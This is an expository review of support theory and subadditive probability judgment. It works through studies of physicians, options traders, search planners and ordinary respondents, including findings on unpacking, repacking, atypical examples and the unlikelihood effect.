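In the 1994 version of support theory, packing an event's parts into one phrase could reduce its support, but the support for an explicit list of the parts equaled the sum of their separate supports, s(B or C) = s(B) + s(C). Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997), in *Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring*, weakened this equality to an inequality, s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C). Several of their studies, with probability and with frequency judgments, showed both kinds of subadditivity, as people gave a list of parts a higher estimate than the packed description of the same event, but a lower one than the sum of their estimates for each part judged separately.

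The theory of 1994 can already explain some of this gap. In the worked example, suppose that the list "B or C" keeps the full support of its parts, 8, and so gets 62%. The parts judged alone still total 73%, because each is judged against a packed alternative that has lost support. To test whether the list itself loses support, a researcher has to hold the alternative constant and ask about B rather than D, C rather than D, and "B or C" rather than D. The odds for each part are 4 to 5. Under the equality, the odds for the list would be 8 to 5, or 62%. In the example they are 7 to 5, or 58%, and this shortfall is explicit subadditivity.

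Rottenstreich and Tversky attributed implicit subadditivity to availability, since listing the parts of an event makes them easier to think of. Availability cannot explain explicit subadditivity, because the same parts appear in the list and in the separate questions, so they proposed two other causes for it.

**Repacking** means mentally combining the items on a list back into the whole category. A respondent who repacks "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" judges homicide in general. In the worked example, a person who repacked completely would give the list the packed support of 5, and one who did not repack at all would give it 8. The value of 7 lies a third of the way from 8 to 5.

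**Anchoring** means that people start from a number and adjust it too little. The respondent judges homicide by an acquaintance, then raises the figure to include homicide by a stranger, but by less than she would have given homicide by a stranger on its own. If she starts from B's support of 4 and adds only 3 for C, though C alone would have a support of 4, the total support for the list is again 7.

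A single judgment is not enough to separate repacking from anchoring, but the items listed should affect them differently. Repacking requires parts that form a familiar whole. People turn "acquaintance or stranger" into "homicide" almost automatically, but they have no everyday name for "lightning or appendicitis." Anchoring requires only a starting number, so it should affect both lists, and it should distort judgments of long lists more because each added part calls for another adjustment.

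Anchoring also raises a problem for the other half of the theory. Even complete repacking only brings a list's support down to that of the packed description, but anchoring can take it lower. If the respondent starts from 4 and adds only 0.5, the list has a support of 4.5, which is less than the packed 5. Listing the parts has then lowered the judged probability, which the left-hand inequality rules out. Experimenters have since found descriptions that lower judgments, and Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that estimates of an outcome fall when people learn the probabilities of the pathways leading to it.

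### Stronger evidence, larger totals

The inequalities set no particular value for r, the fraction of support that the residual keeps. They require only that it is no more than 1, so the sole prediction is a total of at least 100%. Koehler and colleagues wanted a more precise one. If r were the same for every question, doubling the support of every hypothesis would double both the top and the bottom of each ratio, and the total would stay where it was. They proposed instead that the residual keeps less when the focal hypothesis is strong:

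r = 1 − b × s(A)

Here b is a positive constant. The reasoning is that someone with strong evidence that a student majors in psychology has little reason to break "not psychology" down into individual subjects, while someone with weak evidence is more likely to consider economics, political science and sociology in turn.

Suppose that four hypotheses have a support of 2 each and b is 0.1. For each hypothesis, the residual has 80% of the combined support of the other three, or 4.8, so the hypothesis gets a judged probability of 2/(2 + 4.8), or 29%, and the four probabilities add up to 118%. If new evidence doubles every support to 4, the residual has only 60% of the others' combined support, or 7.2. Each hypothesis then gets 4/(4 + 7.2), or 36%, and the total rises to 143%. Koehler and colleagues call this increase the enhancement effect.

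In probability theory, if we know that a student majors in one of four subjects, learning that he subscribes to *Time* magazine can make some of them more likely only by making others less likely. Support, however, can increase for all four at once, since the same fact can be evidence for each.

The experiment on college majors tested the prediction with courses that were either typical or untypical of social science students. To measure support separately from probability, the researchers had another 46 Stanford students rate how closely pairs of academic fields are related, on a scale from 0 to 10. They did not tell the raters which field was a course and which was a major, so that the raters would not estimate probabilities instead. In the table, the first two columns of ratings summarize the figures for the four individual majors.

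| Course | Average rating, four majors | Highest rating, one major | Rating for "the social sciences as a whole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 7.3 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Western civilization | 6.5 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| French literature | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Modern physics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Statistics had the highest average rating of the courses and the highest total probability, 218%, while modern physics had the lowest of both. If the four majors are assumed to be equally supported, the formula for T gives a rough estimate of how much support a residual such as "not economics" kept. For the physics course, the residual kept about 61% of the combined support of the other three majors, compared with only 28% for the statistics course.

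A different mistake could produce similar totals. People asked how likely a statistics student is to major in psychology may instead answer how likely a psychology major is to take statistics. Answering 60% for all four majors would then be reasonable, because students in every one of them can take statistics and the figures need not sum to 100%. Koehler and colleagues designed a further experiment to test this explanation. In another experiment, they gave the same people more evidence in stages instead of comparing different courses, and in another they used readers' ratings of how suspicious each suspect in a crime story seemed. Their discounting formula fitted the data well in every experiment.

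The enhancement effect also counts against some older alternatives to probability theory. Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions allows a person's degrees of belief in exhaustive possibilities to total less than 100%, and the shortfall shrinks as evidence arrives. L. Jonathan Cohen's "Baconian" probabilities also total no more than 100%. In these experiments, readers' judgments totaled more than 100%, and stronger evidence raised the totals further. Both theories are accounts of how evidence bears on belief, so these results refute them only as descriptions of human judgment.

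### Where support comes from

In the worked example, the theory implies only that the support of "B or C" lies between 5 and 8, so any judged probability from 50% to 62% for the list would be consistent with it. A researcher who knows how people judge the packed event can predict the direction in which a list will move their judgments, but not how far, unless she can find out the list's support before anyone judges the list.

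Supports inferred from a single judgment cannot be tested, because some pair of supports will fit any answer. The chain of three teams is a better test, since two judgments fix the supports and the third can be checked against them. But the wording stays the same throughout the chain, so it does not show how support changes when a description is reworded.

The other method is to ask people about support directly, and Koehler and colleagues tried two versions. In one, people rate how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis. They may not distinguish support from probability, in which case their ratings repeat the judgments they are supposed to explain. In the other, people rate a quality that seems relevant, such as how strong a team is or how suspicious a suspect looks. This avoids the confusion, but assumes that the researcher has guessed correctly what people base their probabilities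 on. Using both versions made the results less vulnerable to either weakness.

Even with good ratings of the parts, the support of the packed description is unknown. The ratings of "the social sciences as a whole" suggest how people handle a packed category. For every course except statistics, the rating of the whole was closer to the highest rating for any one major than to the average. Koehler and colleagues suggest that people asked about the whole thought of the subject that best fitted the course, such as sociology for French literature. If packed descriptions generally work this way, "natural causes" gets its support mainly from the most obvious natural cause. But the ratings of the whole cannot be used as the missing support. They are between 25% and 30% of the four majors' summed ratings for every course, while the totals imply that the fraction of support the residual keeps roughly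 doubles between statistics and physics.

Brenner and Koehler addressed the same gap with a more general model, which divides the support for a hypothesis into components, one for each narrower hypothesis it contains. They proposed and tested principles for how these components contribute to the total. Such a model could predict which components lose the most support when they are packed into the broader hypothesis. The original inequalities do not predict this, and they treat a list of obvious causes and a list of obscure ones alike, although the two might well affect a reader differently.

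A further difficulty is that the ratio can represent only one kind of uncertainty. Suppose a person thinks a familiar coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, and has no idea which of two unknown candidates will win a foreign election. The formula assigns 50% in both cases. It also requires her to give heads, judged against the first candidate, the same probability as tails, judged against the second. Narens (2003), in *A theory of belief*, calls this requirement binary symmetry and drops it, arguing that a person can reasonably have less belief in a win for either candidate than in either result of the coin toss.

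In Narens's theory, the degree of belief in A is an ordinary probability multiplied by a factor that belongs to A. The factor can represent how definite the person's knowledge is, or distortion from the mental processing behind the judgment. The sum rule holds among descriptions with the same factor but can fail when the factors differ. Subadditivity can then arise if "natural causes" has a lower factor than "heart disease" or "cancer", even though the underlying probabilities add up correctly. The judged probabilities of two exclusive hypotheses also need not sum to 100%, so binary complementarity can fail. The axioms specify how the factor combines with probability, but a researcher must still measure the factor for a phrase such as "natural causes" before predicting people's judgments.

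## Physicians, basketball fans and search planners: outcomes that must sum to 100%

Who is judging might affect how far the probabilities assigned to a complete set of possibilities add up to more than 100%. The volunteers who guessed strangers' college majors had no training in the task and no reason to care if they were wrong. Physicians, options traders and search planners estimate chances as part of their work. If knowledge or practice eliminates subadditivity, their totals should be close to 100%.

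### One patient, four outcomes

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a patient to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. The patient was a 67-year-old retired farmer who had just had a heart attack, with no complications so far and nothing notable in his medical history. They randomly assigned each physician to judge the probability of one of four outcomes, and told them that colleagues were judging other outcomes.

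| Outcome | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Dies during this hospital stay | 14% |
| Survives the stay but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, so the total is imprecise, but its 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194% is well above 100%. The last two outcomes alone total 124%, so the figures would be incoherent even if the farmer were certain to survive the year. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

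Forgetting is a poor explanation for the excess here, though it could explain why garage mechanics overlooked the faults missing from a fault tree. The outcomes are all ranges of one quantity, how long the man will live, and physicians know that a patient who does not live ten years dies sooner. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore attribute the excess to attention, arguing that each physician concentrated on one range and gave too little weight to the others. If the four outcomes had equal support, the formula for T implies that "any other outcome" had only about 48% of the combined support of the three outcomes it covered.

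To test whether people simply overrate whatever a question asks about, Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the chance that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. If people do overrate the outcome they are asked about, the two averages should also total more than 100%. They were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%, with a confidence interval of 94% to 104%.

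This result also weakens the idea that respondents take the question as a hint, because a hint should raise an estimate whether there is one alternative or three. The control used students, though, and the physicians might have answered differently. Even so, the students put survival at 78%, while the physicians' averages for the three outcomes in which the patient survives his stay total 150%.

### Diagnoses left off the list

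Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 house officers (hospital doctors in training) the case of a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. All of them knew that she had only one condition. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

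With the short list, doctors assigned 50% to "none of the above." With the long list, the same possibilities received a total of 69%, and gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. If the figures summed to 100% as instructed, ectopic pregnancy fell from 19% to 15%. The odds that the actress had some other condition rose from even to more than two to one, although the doctors had no additional information about her.

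Support theory predicts the direction of this change but not all of its detail. The descriptions of gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy were the same on both lists, so their support and the ratio between them should not have changed. But the ratio fell from about 1.6 to about 1.1, because nearly all the lost probability came from gastroenteritis. Perhaps doctors with the short list treated gastroenteritis as the ordinary explanation for stomach pain, and appendicitis replaced it once it was listed.

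The tendency towards equal shares may also have contributed. With six entries on the long list, an equal share is 16.7%, close to the averages for both gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy. The other four entries would together get 67%, and they actually got 69%. Equal shares cannot account for the short-list results, because they would give "none of the above" only 33%.

The wording of a list of diagnoses also affected medical decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether to order a CAT scan for a 43-year-old woman with a fever and a headache, who had long taken steroids for lupus, an autoimmune disease. The short version of the case ended with a statement that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The long version also listed inflammation of the brain's blood vessels, lupus affecting the brain, an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the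 brain. A scan was recommended by 20% of the students who read the short version and 32% of those who read the long one.

The hint explanation is harder to dismiss here. A student who reads that bleeding around the brain is possible may reasonably assume that whoever wrote the case had a reason to mention it, and the experiment did not control for that.

### Teams, divisions and conferences

Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, had people judge probabilities in the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and price bets on the same events. The eight teams belonged to four divisions and the divisions to two conferences, so the possible outcomes were already divided at several levels.

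Exactly one team wins the title, and it belongs to one division and one conference, so coherent judgments total 100% at each level. Support theory predicts a total of 100% for the two conferences but more than 100% for the divisions and teams. If the residual kept 48% of the support its members have separately, as the physicians' total implied, four equally strong divisions would total 164% and eight equally strong teams a little over 180%.

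The bets add a complication, because a price reflects more than a belief. In the model that Fox and Tversky proposed, a person first judges the probability of an event, in the way that support theory describes. She then decides how much weight that probability deserves, in the way that prospect theory describes. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Tversky developed, is an account of how people choose between risky options. One of its claims is that people give small chances more weight than they deserve and large chances less. If C is the sure amount that a person finds as attractive as a bet paying x on event A, the model says

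v(C) = w(P(A)) × v(x)

Here P(A) is the judged probability, w turns it into a weight, and v is the value she places on money.

Suppose a fan gives each of the eight teams a 12.5% chance of winning, so her probabilities sum to 100%, but she weights a 12.5% chance as 18% when she prices bets. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she will price a $100 bet on each team at $18, for a total of $144. Prices that total more than $100 can therefore come from the weighting, from subadditive probabilities or from both. Fox and Tversky needed people's choices between bets with known odds to separate the two causes.

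In classical theory, a bettor who dislikes risk pays no more for a bet than its expected value, which is the probability of winning multiplied by the prize. Coherent probabilities for a complete set of outcomes sum to 1, so the prices of all the bets together cannot exceed one prize. This limit is called the partition inequality. The participants violated it by valuing a full set of bets, which is certain to pay out once, at more than the prize.

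Fox and Tversky found that their model fitted the results, as well as those of another study in which participants judged and bet on economic indicators in a simulated economy. The second study involved no teams, so the pattern does not depend on fans' loyalties.

### What traders will pay

Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, ran a cleaner test by asking professional options traders to price bets with stated probabilities and bets on the future prices of various stocks. The traders priced the bets with stated probabilities at their expected value, so a 30% chance of $100 would be worth $30 to them. Because probability weighting did not distort their prices, the price of a stock bet divided by its prize can stand for the trader's judged probability.

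The prices of the stock bets were not additive. An event raised the price of a bet more when it turned an impossible win into a possible one, or a possible win into a certain one, than when it made a possible win more likely.

An invented example shows how subadditive beliefs produce this pattern. A stock will finish the month in a low, middle or high band, and a trader prices $100 bets on the three bands at $30, $40 and $45, a total of $115. By binary complementarity, the trader values a bet on any two bands at $100 minus the price of the third. The table shows how adding the low band to a bet changes its price.

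| The bet already covers | Price before | Price with the low band added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| Middle band | $40 | $55 | $15 |
| High band | $45 | $60 | $15 |
| Middle and high bands | $70 | $100 | $30 |

If the prices were additive, the low band would always add the same amount. It adds $30 when it is priced alone or completes the full range, but $15 when it is added to one other band. The $15 difference equals the amount by which the three separate prices exceed $100. Fox and colleagues likewise attributed the traders' prices to subadditive judged probabilities.

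Someone who bought all three bets at these prices would lose $15, because the bets would cost $115 and pay out $100 whatever the stock did. Traders have an obvious reason to avoid such losses, yet their prices for the stock bets showed the pattern.

### Ways out of the search area

Search teams divide the map into segments, assign a probability to each one and to everywhere else, and send people to the most likely places. The 32 planners in Hill's study had worked on an average of 26 searches in that role.

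Before seeing any list, the search planners put the chance that the missing hunter was inside the search area at 80% on average, and the chance that he was outside it at 17%. These total 97%, close to the 100% expected under binary complementarity. The totals rose when planners judged either possibility in parts. One group had put the chance that he was inside the area at 82%, but their figures for its five segments totaled 107%. Another group had put the chance that he had left at 19%, but their figures for five ways of leaving totaled 72%, nearly four times as much.

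Hill then asked for the overall figures again. Planners who had considered the exits raised their estimate of the chance that the hunter had left from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.038), but both changes were small. The planners' separate estimates for the exits added up to 72%, while their revised overall estimate was 22%. The 69% that the house officers gave to the unpacked diagnoses was also a sum of separate figures. Adding up separate estimates for the items on a list can therefore inflate the result much more than reading the list does.

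Small differences in the starting estimates can still matter in a search. After each failed search, planners update their estimates with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Suppose that each sweep of the whole area has a 50% chance of finding the hunter if he is there. Each failed sweep then halves the weight on "inside" and leaves the weight on "outside" unchanged. A planner who starts with 14% outside has weights of 86 to 14. After two failed sweeps they are 21.5 to 14, so the chance that he is outside has risen to 39%. A planner who starts with 22% reaches 53% and has reason to extend the search, while the first planner would sweep the same area again.

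The United States Coast Guard calls planners' fixation on one account of what happened "scenario lock". To counter it, Hill suggests having planners list the ways a person could have left the search area before they divide it into segments. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise physicians to spell out the alternatives to a favored diagnosis and to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. But searchers often walk past a lost person the first time, and sometimes the second, so Hill warns that a team with too much faith in the exits might abandon the right area too soon. As a compromise, he proposes that half the planners list exits and half list segments.

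### Expertise and incentives

The planners' totals are comparable across groups only if they include the part of the map that each group did not divide. Adding the 16% that the first group gave to "outside" brings its total to 123%, and adding the 78% that the second group gave to "inside" brings its total to 150%.

| Who judged | Possibilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Search planners | Hunter inside or outside the area | 97% |
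| Medical students | Patient survives or dies in hospital | 99% |
| Search planners | Five segments, or outside | 123% |
| Search planners | Five exits, or inside | 150% |
| Physicians | Four outcomes for a heart patient | 164% |
| Readers of a crime story | Four suspects, before the full evidence | 167% |
| Stanford students and staff | Four college majors | 142% to 218% |

The totals depend more clearly on the number of possibilities than on expertise. They are close to 100% wherever there are two possibilities, and the physicians' 164% is almost the same as the total for people reading a crime story. But the groups judged different subjects in different ways, so we can't tell from the table whether physicians would do better than laypeople on the same medical case.

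Hill compared 16 planners who had planned at least 15 searches with 16 who had planned ten or fewer. The sum of the parts exceeded the whole by an average of 42 points in the experienced group and 36 in the less experienced group. After seeing the list, eight of the experienced planners raised their overall figure for the possibility they had unpacked, compared with three of the less experienced. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 16 people in each group, only a large benefit of experience would have been detectable.

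Hill cites a 2003 study by Cahan and colleagues in which 65% of physicians gave subadditive estimates for the causes of a patient's chest pain, while about a third avoided the error. The error was more common among Hill's search planners and among the people who judged college majors. Training could explain the difference, but the tasks also differed in how easily a person could notice that the figures should add up to 100%.

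Expertise helped the traders most clearly when they priced known odds. Their training had taught them what a 30% chance is worth, but their own probabilities for stocks still did not add up to 100%. The two skills differ because a trader can calculate the value of a stated probability, but must bring evidence to mind to judge a probability for a stock.

There is less evidence on incentives. The physicians and planners judged fictional cases, so their answers had no consequences. The traders' profession rewards coherent prices, but they differ from the other groups in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of money. A direct test would be to pay a randomly chosen half of one group for accurate answers.

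## Lists that leave the judged total unchanged or lower it

The physicians' four outcomes and the search planners' five exits produced totals that were too high, the only error possible under support theory. The theory's formula makes judgments of just two possibilities add up to exactly 100%, and a list of an event's parts cannot have less support than the packed description. Experimenters have found exceptions to both rules. They have also found that a list can lower estimates when it gives a probability for each item, a case the theory does not cover.

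### Two statements about an unfamiliar subject

Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999), in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, studied pairs of statements in which exactly one statement was true. When people knew little about the subject, their average probability judgments for the two statements added up to less than 100%.

In an invented example, researchers tell people that two obscure rivers differ in length. One group puts the chance that the first is longer at 40% on average, and another group puts the chance that the second is longer at 45%. The total is 85%, even though someone with no information has no reason to go below 50% for either river.

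Macchi and colleagues explain totals above and below 100% with one framework, in which the total depends partly on how people gather supporting evidence. A person asked about the first river might look for reasons to think it is long, find none and give a low number, without considering that she has equally little reason to think the second is long. This explanation fits their finding that reminding people of the contrary statement brought the total back to about 100%.

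Support theory's formula cannot produce such a total from any pair of supports. Let r again be the fraction of its support that a possibility keeps when it is the alternative and not the focus of the question. Judgments of 40% and 45% require r to be about 1.35, so a person would have to find more support for a river when it is the alternative than when it is the focus. She might, if she treats her failure to think of evidence for one river as evidence for the other. But then the support for a hypothesis depends on its place in the question, which the formula does not allow. Narens's theory allows such totals, as do models in which people judge from a small sample of remembered cases.

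The exception may be narrow. The search planners and medical students, who knew their subject, gave probabilities that added up to close to 100%. But the intelligence analysts' probabilities for a hypothesis and its complement also added up to less than 100%, so ignorance of the subject may not be the only cause of low totals.

### Horses, tarantulas and other pets

The second rule concerns a single judgment of a list. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, asked for the probability that a businessman does business with either "a European country" or "England, France or some other European country". Listing typical examples of a category did not change the judgment, while listing atypical ones lowered it. The researchers, including Yuval Rottenstreich, who co-wrote the 1997 version of support theory, concluded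 that the theory as it stood could not explain these results.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 first-year students in England and the United States short descriptions of people. One described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others judged how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or the same phrase with horses in place of tarantulas. Tarantulas are a typical pet for a child to hate, and horses are not.

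Two more groups spent a minute memorizing a list of words that included "tarantulas" or "horses", then answered the packed question. The animal was fresh in their minds, but the question did not name it.

| Version of the question | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Packed | 56.2% |
| Names a typical example | 57.3% |
| Names an atypical example | 44.6% |
| Packed, after memorizing a typical example | 55.1% |
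| Packed, after memorizing an atypical example | 55.0% |

Only the atypical example in the question changed the answer, lowering it by nearly 12 points. Each student saw eight questions, but one was dropped because the students' own ratings of what was typical were the opposite of what the researchers expected. The difference between the packed and atypical versions held up across students and across the seven remaining questions, although seven is a small sample.

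The researchers attribute this to people interpreting categories narrowly. Someone who hears "some types of pets" thinks of only a few that Sarah might plausibly hate. Naming one of those in the question adds nothing, but if the question names an unlikely pet, that example takes the place of a likelier one. Memorizing the word beforehand has no effect because people still judge their own idea of the category, which doesn't include horses.

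Invented supports can illustrate the difference between adding an example and replacing one. Suppose that a student thinks of two kinds of pet, each with a support of 6, and that "loves all pets" has a support of 10. The judged probability for the packed question is then 12/22, or 55%. Under support theory, mentioning horses, with a support of 2, adds them to the other two and raises the judgment to 14/24, or 58%. If horses replace one of the two, the total support drops to 8 and the judgment to 8/18, or 44%. If tarantulas, with a support of 6, replace one instead, the judgment stays at 55%.

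Replacement can also raise a judgment. An unusual example with a support of 9 would bring the total to 15 and the answer to 60%. Sloman and colleagues also predicted this effect and found it, according to later work by Hadjichristidis. Similarly, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas (2014), in *Unpacking estimates of task duration*, found that naming unusual parts of a task raised people's estimates of how long it would take if those parts took a long time.

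Someone who reads "horses or some other types of pets" may infer that the researcher means large or friendly animals, and so answer a different question. Hadjichristidis and colleagues tried to prevent this by stating the alternative each time, "as opposed to loving all pets", which makes clear that any hated pet counts. They accept that the example affects how people read the category, but argue that people ordinarily judge categories this way and are not misunderstanding the instructions.

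### What is left of the unpacking rule

These results need not conflict with the experiment on causes of death, because Tversky and Koehler added up separate judgments there, while Sloman and colleagues asked for one judgment of a list. An unlikely example can lower a single judgment, but in a sum every item adds a number that is at least zero.

The evidence that a list raises a single judgment was never as strong. Hadjichristidis and colleagues point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted the increase three times in 1997 and found it twice. One success was the homicide question. In the other, people judged either the probability that a trial would not end in a guilty verdict or the probability that it would end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". A hung jury is easy to forget, so the second wording probably reminded people of a possibility they would have missed, whereas telling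 students that Sarah might hate tarantulas does not.

For support theory, the damage is to the assumption that a list has at least as much support as the packed description. The ratio that turns support into probability is unaffected. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest three repairs:

- an example can have negative support, and so count against the hypothesis;
- people average the support of the examples instead of adding it;
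- named examples replace others that would have come to mind.

Averaging lowers the judgment even if nothing drops out, since the average of 6, 6 and 2 is 4.7. It also explains an earlier result more easily than replacement does. Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood described Linda, a single woman who is outspoken and socially conscious, and found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". That breaks the union rule, because the longer description includes the shorter one. The effect did not appear for a randomly selected American.

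Hadjichristidis and colleagues therefore propose that people average when they judge by resemblance, as with Linda, and add when they judge by frequency. The proposal does not fit all of their own evidence. In a 1999 study, Hadjichristidis and others found that students gave "a natural cause" of death a higher probability than "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause". The list lowered the estimate even though causes of death are clearly a matter of frequency.

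### Similar and diverse examples

Lists can also differ in how much of the category their examples cover. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai (2022) asked Italians for the probability that a randomly chosen Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. Other participants read the same question with Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The researchers had used a pilot study to match the cities in pairs for typicality and support, so the main remaining difference was that the first three are all in Eastern Europe.

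Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, the diverse lists got higher judgments overall. In the first, 86 people judged 12 events like this one, and the average for the packed descriptions fell between the averages for the diverse and similar lists. This ordering is only suggestive, because each group had only about 30 people and the researchers had made no prediction about the packed version. If it is right, listing three examples can raise or lower a category's judged probability, depending on which examples the writer chooses.

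The idea comes from research on how people generalize. People are less convinced that all animals have some feature of the heart when told that tigers, lions and jaguars have it than when told that tigers, chimps and mice do. Daniel Osherson and colleagues explained this by coverage, which is the average similarity between each animal that comes to mind, such as cats, monkeys and squirrels, and the listed animal most like it. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the three big cats might score 0.9 for cats, 0.3 for monkeys and 0.2 for squirrels, an average of 0.47. The mixed list might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.87.

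Warsaw may similarly remind people of Budapest and Prague, so naming all three adds little and may keep their attention on Eastern Europe. Marseilles and Helsinki bring in other regions. People may instead read the first list as asking only about Eastern Europe, in which case a lower answer would be correct. One of the four experiments used a lottery, which makes that misreading unlikely. Hadjichristidis and colleagues do not settle on one mechanism, and mention that people may also be judging how representative the examples are or how close they seem.

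### When detail reminds people of nothing

Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, ran six studies and found that unpacking often makes an event seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. On the narrow-interpretation account, by contrast, familiar examples should not lower the judged probability. They suggest that added detail makes an event seem less simple and reduces the fluency of its description, meaning how easy it is to take in. People then treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely.

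Listing the parts of an event makes them easier to think of, which raises the judged probability, but it also makes the event seem more complicated, which lowers it. The roll of a die is an extreme case, because everyone knows which faces are even, and replacing "an even number" with "a two, a four or a six" only makes the description clumsier. A hung jury is at the other extreme, because the reminder raises the judgment much more than the few extra words lower it.

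Fluency probably does not explain the results for pets. "Tarantulas" and "horses" lengthen the question equally, but only naming horses lowered the answer. If extra detail always lowered estimates, naming tarantulas should have lowered the answer slightly, but the average was a point higher than for the packed question. A single example may add too little detail to matter, while a full list of familiar parts may add enough.

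Biswas, Keller and Burman (2012), in *Making probability judgments of future product failures*, found a related limit when people supplied the list themselves. Consumers who imagined reasons why a product might fail thought failure more likely than those who imagined none. But with more of this imagining, their estimates rose and then fell in an inverted U, which the researchers attribute to two conflicting processes.

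Redden and Frederick's finding violates the same assumption of support theory as the atypical examples did, because the unpacked description has less support than the packed one. The theory could account for this if support also depended on how simple a description feels. Support would then no longer measure evidence alone, and predicting a list's effect would require knowing how hard the list was to read as well as what it reminded people of.

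### Causes that come with their own percentages

In the cases so far, people had to estimate the probabilities themselves, but readers of a health leaflet or risk report often get the numbers along with the list. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, found that providing these numbers can reverse the list's effect.

In their first experiment, all 376 participants read that each person has a 58% chance of a flea bite that causes a new bacterial infection. One group read that a single kind of flea was responsible. A second group read about seven kinds, and a third read about the same seven with the 58% divided among them, such as 8% for one kind. Participants then marked how likely people were to get the infection on an unnumbered slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely", which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

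| What people read, besides the 58% total | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One cause | 56.2 |
| Seven causes | 61.1 |
| Seven causes, each with its percentage | 47.9 |

All three groups read the same 58%. A list of causes raised the second group's rating by about five points, as support theory predicts. Adding percentages to the list lowered the rating to more than eight points below the rating for the total alone.

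Karmarkar and Kupor found the effect for benefits as well as harms, so it was not wishful thinking about danger. In another experiment, some people read that a medicine causes headaches in 70% of users through one protein. Others read that it also does so in 0.001% through a second protein, for a total of 70.001%. The second group rated this slightly greater risk lower, at 6.9 against 7.5 on a scale of 0 to 10. The two groups found the information equally credible.

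Lower judgments of risk could affect what people do. When Karmarkar and Kupor divided a 96% risk from lack of vitamin B12 among 21 proteins, the rating fell from 79 to 54, and the share of people who wanted to know where to buy the vitamin fell from 50.5% to 43.5%. They also tested a US National Institutes of Health factsheet on Alzheimer's disease, which lists the chances of carrying particular genes separately. People who read the original wording judged the risk to be lower than people who read a version that gave only the total.

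Karmarkar and Kupor's explanation is that a small number next to a cause makes people think about why the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these thoughts by something more like averaging than adding. To test this, they asked 601 people to write down their thoughts before rating a 58% chance of a headache. Thoughts about why a headache was unlikely made up 16% of all thoughts among people who had seen a percentage for each cause and 10% among those who had seen only the total. The difference is in the predicted direction but small. They compare the effect with a finding that people who hear from two advisers that something is "likely" conclude that it is very likely, while people who hear "60%" twice conclude that it is 60%.

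### Who gives the low answers

*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (2024), a critique in Psychonomic Bulletin & Review, attributes much of the effect to a few people lowering their ratings a great deal, rather than to everyone lowering theirs a little. In its reanalysis of the original data, the ratings formed two clusters in most of the experiments. Most people who had seen the separate percentages rated the risk close to the stated total, while a small group gave very low ratings.

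Arithmetic errors would produce such a group. Someone who averages the seven flea percentages instead of adding them gets about 8%. If one person in six did this and everyone else averaged 56%, like the people who saw one cause, the overall average would be 48%, almost exactly what Karmarkar and Kupor found. Averaging 70% and 0.001% gives 35%, so a few such people could also explain the headache result.

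The critics repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their ratings. Of those who saw the separate percentages, 61% mentioned the 58% total, compared with 84% of those who saw one cause. The unlikelihood effect was very large (1.17 standard deviations) among people who did not mention the total and absent among those who did. This evidence is only correlational, and people may have made up their explanations after choosing a rating.

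The critics therefore tried to prevent the error in three further studies with about 1,200 people. The gap between the groups was 0.70 standard deviations when people had no help. A pie chart of the percentages reduced it to 0.23. It disappeared when people first solved a similar problem about the share of a city's residents who own a car of one make or another. In a supplementary experiment, the critics asked separately about the chance of infection from a specific flea and from any flea. The separate percentages strongly lowered answers to the first question and had no effect on the second, which suggests that some people in the original study had answered the wrong question.

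The remedies worked less well elsewhere. With the 21 proteins, the pie chart reduced the gap only from 1.39 to 0.87 standard deviations. People given the separate percentages in that scenario never saw the 96% total, and few could have added 21 numbers in their heads. An experiment about pollen is a better test. Everyone read that the chance of an allergic reaction was 86%, and some also read that this was 46% from one pollen plus 40% from another. The sum is easy, and the original ratings had not split into two clusters. Practice at adding reduced the gap from 0.85 to 0.37 standard deviations, and some of it remained among people who remembered the total.

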